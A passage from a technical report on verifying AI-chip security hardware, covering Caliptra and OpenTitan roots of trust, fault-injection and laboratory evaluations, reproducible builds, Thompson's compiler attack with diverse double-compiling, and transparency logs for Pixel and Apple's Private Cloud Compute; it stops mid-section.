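The NCC Group report is out of date for versions after 1.0. Version 2.0 added new cryptography and a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit, with its own firmware, none of which the consultants had seen.

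Much of the later work is verification, which tests whether the circuit does what its designers intended. CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification for Caliptra’s RISC-V VeeR* describes automated tests of the small processor that runs Caliptra's firmware. For version 2.2, Google, Microsoft and lowRISC (the organisation behind the open security chip OpenTitan) have extended the tests to more parts of the circuit, including the encryption hardware and a random-number generator. They use constrained-random testing, in which a program generates large numbers of random but valid inputs, and track which situations the tests have covered.

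This finds design mistakes more systematically than two people can by reading for a month. But auditors look for harmful behaviour that the designers never thought to test, such as the interference with the hashing hardware.

### What the specification leaves out

Publishing Caliptra covers the design of one block, and the CHIPS Alliance says openly where its responsibility ends.

| Out of scope | Why it matters to a sceptic |
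|---|---|
| Integration at the foundry | The manufacturer turns the RTL into a physical layout, normally in private |
| Physical-design countermeasures | The shielding around the fuses depends on that layout |
| Analogue parts | Some circuits on which a chip depends, such as clock generators, are not in the published design |
| Testing and set-up after manufacture | The factory handles chips at this stage before they are locked |
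| Attacks that open the package | An owner with a laboratory can attempt them |
| Operational security at the factory | A careless or dishonest worker could copy a device secret |

The specification also leaves certification to others. It sets some goals for the work it excludes, for example that an attacker should have to destroy the chip to read the device secret from its fuses. But whether a product meets this goal depends on its layout, which outsiders normally cannot see.

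Someone who copies a chip's secret at the factory can impersonate the chip without altering it. In subsystem mode, the manufacturer can generate the chip's seed on the chip itself, on outside equipment, or by combining the two. A seed generated outside has been on another machine, where it could be copied. The factory must also certify the chip's identity key. The CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 alone could not stop an attacker between the chip and the certificate server from substituting their own key. Version 2.0 protects certificate requests against alteration.

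Buyers who do not trust the factory can add their own secret. Caliptra has two 16-byte fuse slots for random data from the owner, and it derives a further identity key from this data and the device secret. Someone who copied the device secret at the factory cannot calculate the new key. The owner has to add the data in a secure place, record the new identity and accept only that identity from then on. The protection fails if an attacker can later read the fuses, for instance when the owner sends the chip back for repair, or if a hidden circuit records the owner's data. A second-hand buyer may also find both slots already used.

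### How a buyer could recognise the real block

The Apache licence lets anyone modify Caliptra and put the changed copy in a product. The project uses its trademark to discourage this. Products must pass a trademark audit before their makers can claim to use Caliptra, according to *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a webinar notice from the electronics-testing company Keysight. Tetrel also sells these audits. The committee of founders sets the trademark policy, so the companies that build Caliptra into their chips also decide which products can use the name.

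To use the Caliptra name for the version 2 subsystem, a manufacturer must include six components unchanged, among them the Caliptra core, the fuse controller and the Manufacturer Control Unit. It may add its own clocks, mailboxes and firewalls around them and decide how Caliptra's debugging levels apply to the rest of the chip. Even unmodified copies can differ between products, because the CHIPS Alliance's integration guide lets the manufacturer choose settings such as the mode and the source of random numbers, and replace a small module that switches clocks on and off.

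A buyer who wants more than the name could work through a list of checks:

- Ask the manufacturer for the RTL version, its integration settings and the trademark audit, including the parts of the design that the auditor saw.
- Ask for the short SAFE report and check the auditor's signature and the scope.
- Confirm that the product meets the specification's demands on the surrounding chip. For example, no replaceable code may read the fuses that hold Caliptra's secrets.
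- Build the firmware from the public source and compare its hashes with those in the chip's signed report.
- Burn in the owner's key hash and confirm that the chip reports it.

Most of these checks depend on the manufacturer's cooperation. The buyer can do the firmware comparison alone, and it is strong evidence about the firmware if the chip measures and reports it correctly. The comparison does not cover the circuit or the ROM, because Caliptra measures neither. The ROM takes the first measurement but does not measure itself.

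An auditor who receives the manufacturer's design files can also compare the Caliptra block in them with the published version, but this doesn't check the finished silicon.

### Which chips contain Caliptra

The founders made public commitments early. In the 2.0 specification, the CHIPS Alliance (2025) calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for the chips that Google and Microsoft design for their own clouds and for AMD's server products. In the chip industry, an intercept is the product generation in which a new component is due to appear. The passage gives no model names or dates, and its term "cloud silicon" could include ordinary processors as well as AI chips. It also doesn't mention a commitment by Nvidia, which is a founder and contributed to the specification.

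There is less evidence of Caliptra in products. ABI Research, a market research firm, reported that cloud companies were increasingly building Caliptra into their systems, but a buyer needs to know whether a particular chip contains it. Axiado offers server security processors that integrate Caliptra, but these protect the machine around an AI chip and do not train large models. This evidence neither establishes nor rules out that a particular AI chip on sale in 2026 contains Caliptra. A commitment to a product line is not enough for a regulator who wants to rely on Caliptra and would need the model number, Caliptra version and mode for each chip.

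### What Caliptra does not do

Caliptra identifies a chip and reports what firmware it is running. In subsystem mode it also blocks firmware that lacks the right signatures. But none of its services counts computation, checks where the chip is or requires a licence, so an owner can use correctly signed firmware to train any model. If someone wrote governance firmware for the chip, Caliptra could measure it and confirm that it was the expected version. That firmware would contain the rules, and it would rely on circuits outside Caliptra's control to meter computation.

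Version 2.1 does include one function, OCP L.O.C.K., that withholds something from the rest of the chip. In storage drives, Caliptra manages the key that encrypts the drive's contents and releases it to the drive's controller. A licence for an AI chip could work similarly, and one of the designs for governance hardware would extend Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance's security claims for the drives end when Caliptra releases the key, after which the user depends on the manufacturer's controller.

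In an AI chip, too, Caliptra could be completely open while the circuits that do the calculations, the processors that manage them and their firmware remained secret. Its signed report would then consist mostly of hashes of closed files, as the H100's reports do.

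## OpenTitan, an open security chip in commercial production

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a complete security chip, whereas Caliptra is a block inside a larger processor. The chip provides secure boot, key management and encryption for the computer around it. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip maker, manufactures it, and Google uses it in Chromebooks. Because the chip is on the market, we can compare what the project publishes with the manufactured product.

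### From launch to Chromebooks

Google started the project after years of buying roots of trust from outside vendors. According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the company had shipped devices with these chips since 2009, but the vendors gave it little or no access to the source. By 2014 it had decided to design its own, the Titan chips.

In 2018 Google began OpenTitan with lowRISC, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge, England, and other partners. The project was announced publicly in November 2019, according to the timeline on its website. It froze the RTL design of its first chip, Earl Grey, in June 2023 and had working samples by February 2024. Nuvoton started fabricating the production version in February 2025. In March 2026, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale.

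In the March announcement, Google said that it was preparing to deploy the chip in its data centres and expected to do so later in 2026, a forecast that lowRISC (2026) repeated. There is no public confirmation that this had happened by early December. In November, *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) named only Chromebooks as products containing OpenTitan, although four of its five authors had done the work at Google. An overview of Google's data-centre hardware from September 2024 lists OpenTitan among the projects used in its Titan chips, but it predates Nuvoton's production and so cannot refer to the production chip.

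OpenTitan's public code grew from 2,500 commits (recorded changes) at launch to over 29,200 by March 2026, and more than 275 people had contributed by then. The project runs over 40,000 tests every night. Google reports above 90% for both code coverage (the share of the design's code that the tests exercise) and functional coverage (the share of situations on the engineers' own list that the tests reach). As with Caliptra's tests, high coverage is weak evidence of how the design behaves in situations that nobody thought of.

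### Who signs what

OpenTitan divides control between two parties. The silicon creator is the company whose public keys the factory puts into the chip. The silicon owner is whoever currently has the right to decide which firmware the chip runs after its first stages. They can be the same company. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes four stages:

| Stage | Who signs it | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
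| ROM | Nobody; it is part of the silicon | Nobody |
| ROM_EXT, an extension of the ROM held in rewritable memory | Creator | Creator |
| BL0, the bootloader | Owner | Owner |
| Kernel and everything after it | Owner | Owner |

An older version of OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes the creator's public keys as part of the ROM. They are now stored in one-time-programmable memory, which the factory writes and then locks. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that this lets the creator load different keys into different product variants without making a new ROM. The memory has four slots for conventional signature keys and four for keys of SLH-DSA, a signature scheme meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

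If someone steals a creator key, the creator can mark the key's slot as revoked. The project's documents conflict on which chips this protects. *Root Keys in OTP* says the slot's status stays writable so that it can change after the chip is sold, but *Secure Boot* warns that revocation does not protect chips made before the theft became known. A buyer would need to ask which description applies to their chip.

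A signer can also limit a firmware release to particular chips. As OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* sets out, the ROM reads details such as the device's identity from the hardware and includes them in the hash that it checks:

digest = SHA-256(constraints read from the hardware followed by the rest of the image)

If the signer prepared the image for a different chip, the hash differs and the signature check fails. This is useful for restricting debugging firmware to a single laboratory sample. However, the creator could also sign a special ROM_EXT for one customer's chips, and other customers could not discover it by examining their own.

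### How a chip changes hands

Ownership transfer lets a buyer replace the seller's keys with their own. OpenTitan's draft protocol aims to do this "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer". A sale works as follows:

1. The seller signs an unlock command with a key reserved for this purpose. The command includes a random number stored in the chip, which changes after each use so that nobody can replay an old command. The seller can open the chip to any new owner or name one by their public key.
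2. The chip restarts. ROM_EXT checks the command and opens a page of memory for the new owner's settings.
3. The buyer writes their public keys and settings into that page and signs them with their owner key. They also load firmware signed with one of their application keys.
4. The chip tries to start the buyer's firmware. If this fails, it goes back to the seller's, and the buyer can try again.
5. The buyer signs an activation command, and ROM_EXT locks the chip to its new owner.

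A chip that ends up without a valid owner cannot accept a new one until the company responsible for that product variant repairs it. An earlier specification, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, lets the creator approve a new owner for an unlocked chip but not unlock a chip that someone owns. It also allows product variants with a permanent owner, so buying an OpenTitan chip does not guarantee the right to take ownership of it.

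### What the buyer can never replace

After a transfer, the new owner controls the bootloader and all later firmware. The owner also decides which keys may sign that firmware, how the chip protects its storage and what its rescue mode permits, and can reset the bootloader's rollback counter. Google says owners no longer need a second signature from the manufacturer and are "in full control" of their update schedule. Caliptra, by contrast, requires the manufacturer to sign every release.

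However, the owner has to accept the circuit, the ROM and the secret root key that the factory loaded. The owner must also trust the creator for the life of the chip. ROM_EXT runs at every start before any of the owner's code, checks the owner's signatures and carries out ownership transfers. A malicious version could ignore the owner's keys, and only the creator can sign a replacement. *Secure Boot* presents it as a benefit that a new owner has to trust only the creator and not the previous owners. That helps the buyer of a second-hand server more than it helps a state that distrusts the creator.

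A large customer could avoid this by ordering a variant with its own keys in the creator's slots. *Root Keys in OTP* provides for owners who act as "effective Silicon Creators". The customer could then sign ROM_EXT itself, but it would have to arrange this before manufacture and would still depend on the factory for the silicon and the ROM.

An AI chip would more likely use the integrated version of OpenTitan, which a manufacturer builds into a larger chip. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a second ROM in this version for the manufacturer's own start-up code. The creator can correct mistakes in it by writing and signing a patch, which the chip stores in its fuses. The project recommends that manufacturers put as little of their own code as possible in this ROM and publish it so that others can audit it.

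The division of control would also affect who could change governance firmware. If governance firmware were part of the owner's code, the owner could replace it. A regulator who checked the chip's attestation would see the change, because the last attestation key depends on the bootloader and the owner's settings, much as in Caliptra. If it were part of ROM_EXT, the owner could not remove it, but would have to trust the creator with every later version.

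### Open source, closed silicon

Google lists the RTL, its test code, integration guidelines and reference firmware as open source, but the manufactured chip contains more than these. Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022) give some direct evidence of this in *SYNFI*, because they analysed OpenTitan with both open tools and the project's "internal, proprietary" design tools. Tests of the finished chip add more evidence, particularly the laboratory study in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*.

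| Part | Open? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RTL and its tests | Yes | On Google's list |
| ROM_EXT and reference firmware | Yes | Google lists the reference firmware, and MacDonald and colleagues analysed the ROM_EXT source |
| Specifications | Yes, though some are drafts | On the project's website |
| Physical attack tests | Yes | Fraunhofer AISEC used and helped to improve them |
| Cell library: ready-made drawings of the logic gates | No | Nasahl and colleagues describe it as commercial |
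| Commercial netlist | Apparently not | It comes from the proprietary tools and is not on Google's list |
| Memory arrays and analogue circuits | Apparently not | RTL describes digital logic, and Google lists nothing that would cover their physical design |
| Layout | Apparently not | Google's list of hardware material stops at the RTL |
| Factory provisioning | In part at most | Google promised reference firmware for this step in 2025; the secrets and the factory's own records are a separate matter |

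The last row covers the loading of keys and identities, which a buyer cannot watch. Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes an automated machine that handles the company's own Titan chips in a secure room with four cameras and nobody inside. Each chip generates its own secret and burns it into its fuses, and the device that registers the chip never receives the secret. A manufacturer of OpenTitan chips could use a similar procedure and publish all its code, but the buyer would still have to trust that the factory followed the procedure.

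### Why the repository does not describe a particular die

OpenTitan's repository cannot show what is on a particular die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer), even if the factory is honest.

The design software that turns RTL into gates can remove defences that are visible in the source. Many protections against physical attacks duplicate part of a circuit and compare the copies, and the software may remove the duplicate as redundant to save space. Nasahl and colleagues checked the commercial netlist for this problem. Outsiders can run the same check on a netlist they make with open tools, but finding the duplicate there doesn't show that the commercial tools kept it.

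The repository also keeps changing after manufacture. In the current *Secure Boot* document, Earl Grey checks signatures made with ML-DSA, another scheme designed to resist quantum computers. But Google says that the chip now in Chromebooks uses SLH-DSA and that ML-DSA will come with the second generation. Someone who relied on today's specification to understand a Chromebook would therefore get the wrong signature scheme. They would need the exact source version Nuvoton used to make the chip, and a reason to believe it was the right one.

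The chip's own report also cannot reveal an extra circuit elsewhere on the die. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the creator identity attests to the device's authenticity and to the configuration of its ROM and one-time-programmable memory. An extra circuit would not change that configuration. Finding one requires physical inspection, which is harder without the layout.

### Flaws found in the public design

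Outside researchers and the project's own engineers have improved the design by analysing it. Nasahl and colleagues came from both groups, with most at Google or lowRISC and others at Graz University of Technology. They studied fault injection, which means deliberately disturbing a running chip.

Their tool, SYNFI, models such a mistake by changing the function of a gate in the netlist. It gives the altered circuit and an unaltered copy the same inputs, and a solver searches for a case in which the outputs differ and no alarm goes off. This lets engineers find weak points before they pay to have a chip made.

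The tool showed that a single fault could break the security of OpenTitan's AES block, which encrypts data, if it hit the counter for the encryption rounds, certain control circuits or the signals that coordinate them. The researchers designed protections, tested the block again and added the changes to the public project in time for the 2023 freeze. They also confirmed that some existing defences worked. For example, a fault could not move a production chip into the debugging state used for returned devices without being detected.

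*Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) reports another correction. Researchers traced how information flowed through the controller for the one-time-programmable memory, which now holds the creator's keys. They found a weakness and wrote a hardware patch, which the project accepted.

Finding flaws has since become much cheaper. MacDonald and colleagues built Mjolnir, a system of AI agents that reads a root of trust's source code, looks for security flaws and tries to reproduce them with the project's own tests. Many flaws are failures to check who may give a command, and these don't crash the program, so the agents also receive a description of what the project is meant to protect. The researchers also ran Mjolnir on Caliptra and found new flaws.

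One scan of OpenTitan's ROM_EXT cost about $47, and one scan of part of Earl Grey's RTL cost about $146. The scans found three bugs in ROM_EXT and five in the RTL, and the project's maintainers confirmed all eight as previously unknown and security-relevant. "Security-relevant" here includes missing protections as well as errors that an attacker could exploit directly, and nobody had to demonstrate an attack on a real chip. Further scans of OpenTitan would probably find more bugs, because the RTL scan covered only 23,500 lines and repeated scans of Caliptra by the same system found different flaws each time.

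The creator can fix ROM_EXT with a signed update. If the five RTL bugs are also in the version that Nuvoton manufactured, they will remain in those chips permanently. MacDonald and colleagues have withheld the details of all eight bugs while the project works on fixes.

### The laboratory evaluation

Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute for applied security research, has attacked the chip itself. It tested both engineering samples and production silicon, and assumed an attacker with advanced equipment and physical access. Its staff etched and milled the packages to expose the dies. They located important components by recording the faint light that working transistors give off. The experiments then used several methods:

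- In side-channel analysis, the testers measure physical effects of a computation, such as power use, and try to work out secret keys from them.
- In laser fault injection, they aim a laser at a small area of the die to cause an error.
- Electromagnetic fault injection causes errors with a pulse from a nearby coil.

The targets included the main processor core, the memory, the encryption circuits and the accelerator for the large-number arithmetic used in digital signatures. lowRISC supplied test firmware and advice on silicon security.

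The published results give little detail. In Fraunhofer AISEC's 2026 press release, *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, the institute and lowRISC say the work led to "several hardening measures" and better tools for future chips and deployments. They do not say which attacks succeeded, how long these took or which weaknesses remain in the production chips. A regulator needs this information to estimate how hard it would be for an owner to extract a key. The institute's laboratory site is certified for evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international security standard, but this does not certify OpenTitan itself.

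Fraunhofer AISEC worked with the design teams from Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton and has joined the OpenTitan coalition as a testing partner, so its description of the evaluation as independent needs some qualification. But the attack tests are public, and anyone with the equipment can adapt and repeat them, an advantage that critics of Clipper lacked. The chip was also due to appear on a demonstration board from lowRISC, according to CNX Software's *Nuvoton introduces the first security chip based on OpenTitan* (2025).

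### Does publishing the defences help attackers?

Ordinary programs represent true and false as 1 and 0, so an attacker who flips one bit can turn a failed check into a successful one. OpenTitan's firmware defends against this by using the hexadecimal values 739 and 1d4, which differ in eight bits. After certain decisions, the code also checks the same value again in case a fault made the processor skip the first check.

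An attacker who reads this learns that one fault will not be enough and can plan for two. He can also search the source for decisions that the programmers forgot to protect, and practise on a simulation before risking a real chip. Nasahl and colleagues acknowledge that an open design lets attackers look for weak points, and conclude that designers must verify their defences rigorously. AI agents make this search affordable for almost anyone, since the two scans of OpenTitan together cost less than $200.

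The case for publication is that hiding a weakness does not remove it. A closed chip may have the same missing protection, with only the maker's staff and contractors looking for it. And secrecy only delays an owner who can take the chip apart. Google cites Kerckhoffs's principle for its own infrastructure, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. MacDonald and colleagues argue that attackers can already use general-purpose AI models to write exploits, so defenders gain more than attackers do from a tool that finds flaws before release.

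Kerckhoffs's principle applies better to keys than to physical defences. An attacker who knows the whole system still has no practical way around a good key, but a duplicated circuit or repeated check only makes the attack harder, and knowing about it can save him some of that work. OpenTitan publishes its logic but apparently not its layout, so he still has to find the right spot on the die. The missing layout also makes it harder for a buyer to check the die for changes.

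The timing of disclosure probably matters more than the general argument about openness. The AES weaknesses became public in 2022, which helped defenders because the project could still correct the circuit. An RTL flaw disclosed after manufacture helps attackers for as long as the chips remain in use, which is why even the developers of an open tool are withholding details. A government that wanted open governance hardware would do best to publish the design long before production and pay people to attack it. If it waited until the chips went on sale, their owners would get the same information, but the designers could no longer use it to improve those chips.

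## Checking that shipped firmware matches its public source

Compilers translate source code into machine code, and other tools pack that into the firmware file that a chip runs. A company can publish harmless source and ship a file that does something else. An attacker who controls the build machine can also tamper with the file without the company knowing. Someone who has both the source and the file cannot easily detect a mismatch, because machine code is hard to read and two builds of the same source usually differ even without tampering. British inspectors had this problem when they could not match Huawei's files to the source the company had given them.

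Outsiders can check whether shipped firmware matches its public source by repeating the build. If several of them get exactly the shipped file, an attacker would have had to corrupt all their machines in the same way to hide a mismatch. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, a talk about the free operating system Debian, says that a reproducible build depends on the build environment and the build instructions as well as the source. The distributor decides what counts as part of the build environment, and therefore what everyone else has to copy.

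### Why two honest builds differ

Dates cause the most trouble when developers try to build identical files from the same source code, according to *Timestamps*, a guide from the Reproducible Builds project. Many build tools write the current time into the files they produce. The project recommends a setting named SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which holds a fixed number of seconds since 1 January 1970. Tools that support it write this value instead of the current time. For other tools, the builder can delete the dates afterwards or load a library that gives programs a false time.

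Compilers also record the source folder's path so that programmers can trace errors later. Two people who keep the source in different folders therefore get different files. Reproducible Builds' *Build path* lists compiler options that replace the start of each path with fixed text. Alternatively, everyone can build in a folder with the same path.

File order matters because a computer may list the files in a folder in any order, and some tools process them in that order. Sorting the list first solves this. Reproducible Builds also warns about random numbers, parallel tasks that finish in a different order each time, and tools that adapt their output to the build machine's processor.

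Different versions of a compiler may produce different output, so Reproducible Builds' *Deterministic build systems* treats the compiler version as part of the build environment that rebuilders have to copy. Debian records the original build for this purpose.

Old build tools can become hard to find. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that the app collection F-Droid had earlier confirmed as reproducible (summarised by Reproducible Builds, July 2026). They could still build 83%, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% passed overall. Missing dependencies (other software that the build needs) caused 76% of the failed builds. Owners may run an AI chip for years, so a vendor would have to archive the tools along with the source.

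Outsiders cannot recreate a signature embedded in firmware because they do not have the private key. Reproducible Builds' *Embedded signatures* describes three solutions. The developer can publish the signature separately for rebuilders to paste into their own build, or rebuilders can use a tool that either skips the signature when comparing files or strips it from the official file. Such a tool could also hide a malicious change, so it has to be simple enough to audit. Pasting is safer for firmware because rebuilders can then compare the complete files.

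The developer does not always control the last step before delivery. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal.

### How much of Debian outsiders can rebuild

Debian consists of tens of thousands of packages, and its developers have worked on reproducibility for more than ten years. Levsen gave these figures on 9 May 2026 for a service that tries to rebuild the packages Debian actually distributes:

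| Debian version | Packages | Rebuilt identically | Source packages with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forky, the next release | For ordinary PC and server processors | 97.2% | 512 |
| Forky | For any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| Trixie, the current release | For ordinary PC and server processors | 95.6% | 803 |
| Trixie | For any processor | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| Security updates to Trixie | For ordinary PC and server processors | 82.7% | 15 |

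The service copies Debian's original build conditions. In a stricter test that deliberately varies those conditions, Reproducible Builds counts 36,485 Forky packages (95.4%) as reproducible.

Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* in May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if the rebuilding service cannot reproduce it, and blocks new versions of existing packages that are no longer reproducible. Packages that were already failing can stay for now, and developers can ask for exceptions. Levsen calls full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical", which suggests that a regulator could require it.

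Without such a requirement, the figures can be much lower. Dietrich and colleagues, whose work Reproducible Builds also summarised in July, studied 12,180 popular releases of Python packages. One tool's rebuilds matched the published file byte for byte in only 15.4% of cases, and another's in 19.1%. A third tool, which ignores differences that its rules treat as harmless, accepted many more, but its users have to trust those rules.

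Firmware is harder to verify than an operating system in one respect. A Debian user can do without a package that fails the test, but a chip usually loads its firmware as a few large files, and one stray date changes the hash of the whole file. But a vendor controls the tools that build its firmware and has far less code to fix. The volunteers behind OpenWrt, an open operating system for internet routers, already have a public page of verification rebuilds that covers complete firmware images.

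### Trusting the compiler

If every rebuilder uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all produce the same corrupted file and their hashes will match. Muto and Suzaki make this point in a paper that Reproducible Builds (2026) reported on in June. They propose recording which files the build tools actually read, so that others can check the process as well as the result.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had shown in 1984 how far such an attack could go. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, he described a compiler that he could corrupt without leaving anything in its source:

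1. He changes the compiler's source so that, whenever the compiler translates the Unix login program, it adds a second password that only he knows. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can still see this.
2. He adds another change. Whenever the compiler translates a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into that copy.
3. He builds the corrupted compiler once, installs it and restores the original source.

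From then on, the source of both programs is clean. But people need the installed compiler to build a new one from that source, and the installed compiler puts both changes back each time. A corrupted compiler could also alter governance firmware, for example by making the meter skip part of the computation, and a review of the firmware's source would not find the change.

David A. Wheeler proposed a test for such attacks in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. He called it diverse double-compiling. Let C be the suspect compiler, s its source and T a second compiler, preferably one that unrelated people wrote:

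A = s compiled with T

B = s compiled with A

T translates code differently, so A and C contain different instructions, but they should behave the same way because both are supposed to be translations of s. If C has not been tampered with and was built by compiling s with C itself, B must be identical to C, bit for bit. If C contains Thompson's changes and T does not, B will not contain them and will differ from C.

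The test works only if the compiler being tested, C, always gives the same output for the same input. The second compiler, T, may be slow, old or have other faults, as long as it translates C's source code, s, correctly and does not contain the same trap. Wheeler applied the test to GCC, a widely used compiler, and also used it to detect a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. A match shows that C corresponds to its source, but people still have to read that source.

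Other programmers avoid the suspect compiler by building a new one, starting from a tiny program. The GNU Guix project, which develops another free operating system, announced in 2023 that it could build its packages from a starting program of 357 bytes. This program only turns typed hexadecimal digits into bytes, and a person can check it by hand. The programmers use it to build a slightly more capable program, then an assembler, a simple C compiler, some old versions of GCC and finally a modern one. Each step starts from source that people can read. The builds still run on an existing operating-system kernel and processor, which could also contain a trap.

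A sceptical government could use either method on the compiler for an AI chip's firmware if that compiler is open source. If it is proprietary, outsiders may be able to repeat the build but cannot examine the compiler.

### How a transparency log works

A reproducible build shows that one firmware file matches the source, but the vendor could still sign a different file for a single customer. A transparency log exposes this only if customers refuse any file missing from it.

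Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes such a log as a Merkle tree, a structure in which each item is a hash of the two items below it. Take a log with eight releases, and let h1 to h8 be the hashes of its entries. The log's operator hashes them in pairs:

h12 = hash(h1 followed by h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78

h1234 = hash(h12 followed by h34), and likewise h5678

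root = hash(h1234 followed by h5678)

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, producing a signed summary called a checkpoint. Changing any entry would change every hash above it, including the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular release is in the log. For the third release, the operator supplies h4, h12 and h5678. The user computes h3 from the release's entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the release is in the log. To fake a proof, the operator would need two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find these for a good hash function.

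An inclusion proof contains one hash for each level of the tree. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so each proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A list of the hashes of all the entries would take up about 33.6 million bytes. If the log doubles in size, the proof grows by only one hash.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries and has not changed or removed old ones. Suppose a user kept the root from when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78, and the user checks two equations:

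old root = hash(h1234 followed by h56)

new root = hash(h1234 followed by hash(h56 followed by h78))

Both equations use the same h1234 and h56, which cover the first six entries. If both hold, those entries are the same in the old log and the new one.

Neither proof stops an operator from keeping two logs and showing one to the public and the other, with an extra release, to a single victim. Each log would be consistent with itself, so all its proofs would pass. Independent parties called witnesses guard against this. A witness remembers the last checkpoint it accepted and signs a new one only after checking that the new log extends the old one. After the two logs diverge, an honest witness who has signed a checkpoint of one will not sign a checkpoint of the other.

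Users then accept only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed. With five witnesses and a requirement of four signatures, two conflicting checkpoints would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. For a chip that rival states have to trust, each state could appoint some of the witnesses, and the requirement could be set high enough that no side's witnesses could approve conflicting checkpoints on their own. Witnesses check only how the log grows, so someone else has to read the entries and examine the releases.

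### Pixel phones

Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) announced a public log of the official system software for the Pixel 6 and later Pixel phones. Each entry contains the build's name and a hash that represents the operating-system images.

To check a phone, its owner connects it to a computer and reads both values. A small open-source program rebuilds the log entry from these values, fetches the other hashes it needs to compute the root, and compares that root with the one in Google's checkpoint. It then prints "OK" or "FAILURE".

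The log helps if someone steals Google's signing key. The thief could sign a malicious version that the phone would accept, but it would not be in the log, because adding an entry is a separate process from signing. In May 2026, Google extended this logging to its Android apps and to the parts of Android it updates separately, for versions released after 1 May. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* describes a signature as "a certificate of origin" and the log as "a certificate of intent". If a Google-signed app from after that date is missing from the log, Google did not mean to release it.

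According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, the company claims in the log only that the files are its official ones, not that they match public source. Google audits the code before release, and the owner has to trust those audits.

The check has other weaknesses for someone who distrusts Google. The phone's own software supplies the two values, so malicious software could presumably supply those of a clean version. Google offers a fuller procedure for more certainty. The owner's check also uses the checkpoint on Google's website and does not require a witness's signature. Google says that third parties continually check the log's growth, and it has published software for doing so. To rule out a second log, however, an owner would have to compare checkpoints with those third parties. The phone also works normally whether or not anyone performs the check.

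### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple makes the check automatic. Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac on remote servers. Those servers have to decrypt a request to answer it, so users need some assurance about the software that handles their data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how this works:

1. Apple adds the measurements (hashes) of all the code in a release to a public, append-only log.
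2. Each server sends a signed report of the software it is running, along with its public key.
3. The user's device compares the report with the log. It encrypts the key to the request only for servers whose measurements match a logged release.
4. A server with unlisted software cannot decrypt the request.

Researchers can download the software of every production release and compare it with the log. Apple includes its security processor's firmware and the bootloader in readable form, which it had not done for any earlier product, and supplies tools for running the server software on a Mac. It has promised source code for only some of the parts that matter for security, so researchers have to work out what most of the system does from machine code.

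Apple publishes each release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the related software updates become available first. A device can therefore trust a release for some weeks before any outsider has examined it. The log prevents Apple from later denying or replacing the release, but it doesn't stop the release from handling users' data in the meantime.

Apple photographs the hardware components at high resolution before it seals each server, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. In Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's claims about its server setup for the year to April 2026. The public can read the auditor's opinion of this work but cannot repeat the work.

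In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run the service on Google Cloud, its first use of servers outside its own data centres. As InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reported, these servers contain Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. This makes the service the closest thing in use to a check on an AI chip's firmware, although it is meant to protect users' data, not to enforce rules on the chip's owner.

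Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additional protections for servers that Apple did not build. Apple keeps an append-only record of every machine in the fleet. It also requires the software report for any component that could leak user data if corrupted to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a flaw or backdoor in one is not enough to forge the report. Apple planned to phase in all the protections during a summer preview and promised to publish all the binaries, the finished program files. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the software that runs the host machines.

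The three projects leave outsiders with different amounts to check:

| System | Source that outsiders can build from | What they can only inspect | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | Nearly all of it, with 97.2% of Forky's PC and server packages coming out identical | Packages that do not yet rebuild identically | The source of some device firmware that Debian passes on from manufacturers |
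| Pixel | Android's public source, but the log does not link it to the phone's files | The official system files | The source of Google's own apps, and its audits |
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's servers | The few parts whose source Apple publishes | The software of every production release | Most of the source, the chip designs and the factory records |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | The host software | The other binaries, as Apple has promised | The designs of the Intel and Nvidia chips |

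### A governance update, from commit to attested hash

Suppose a vendor wants to change the firmware that counts an AI chip's computation, and both a regulator and a foreign buyer want to check the change. The methods above could fit together as follows:

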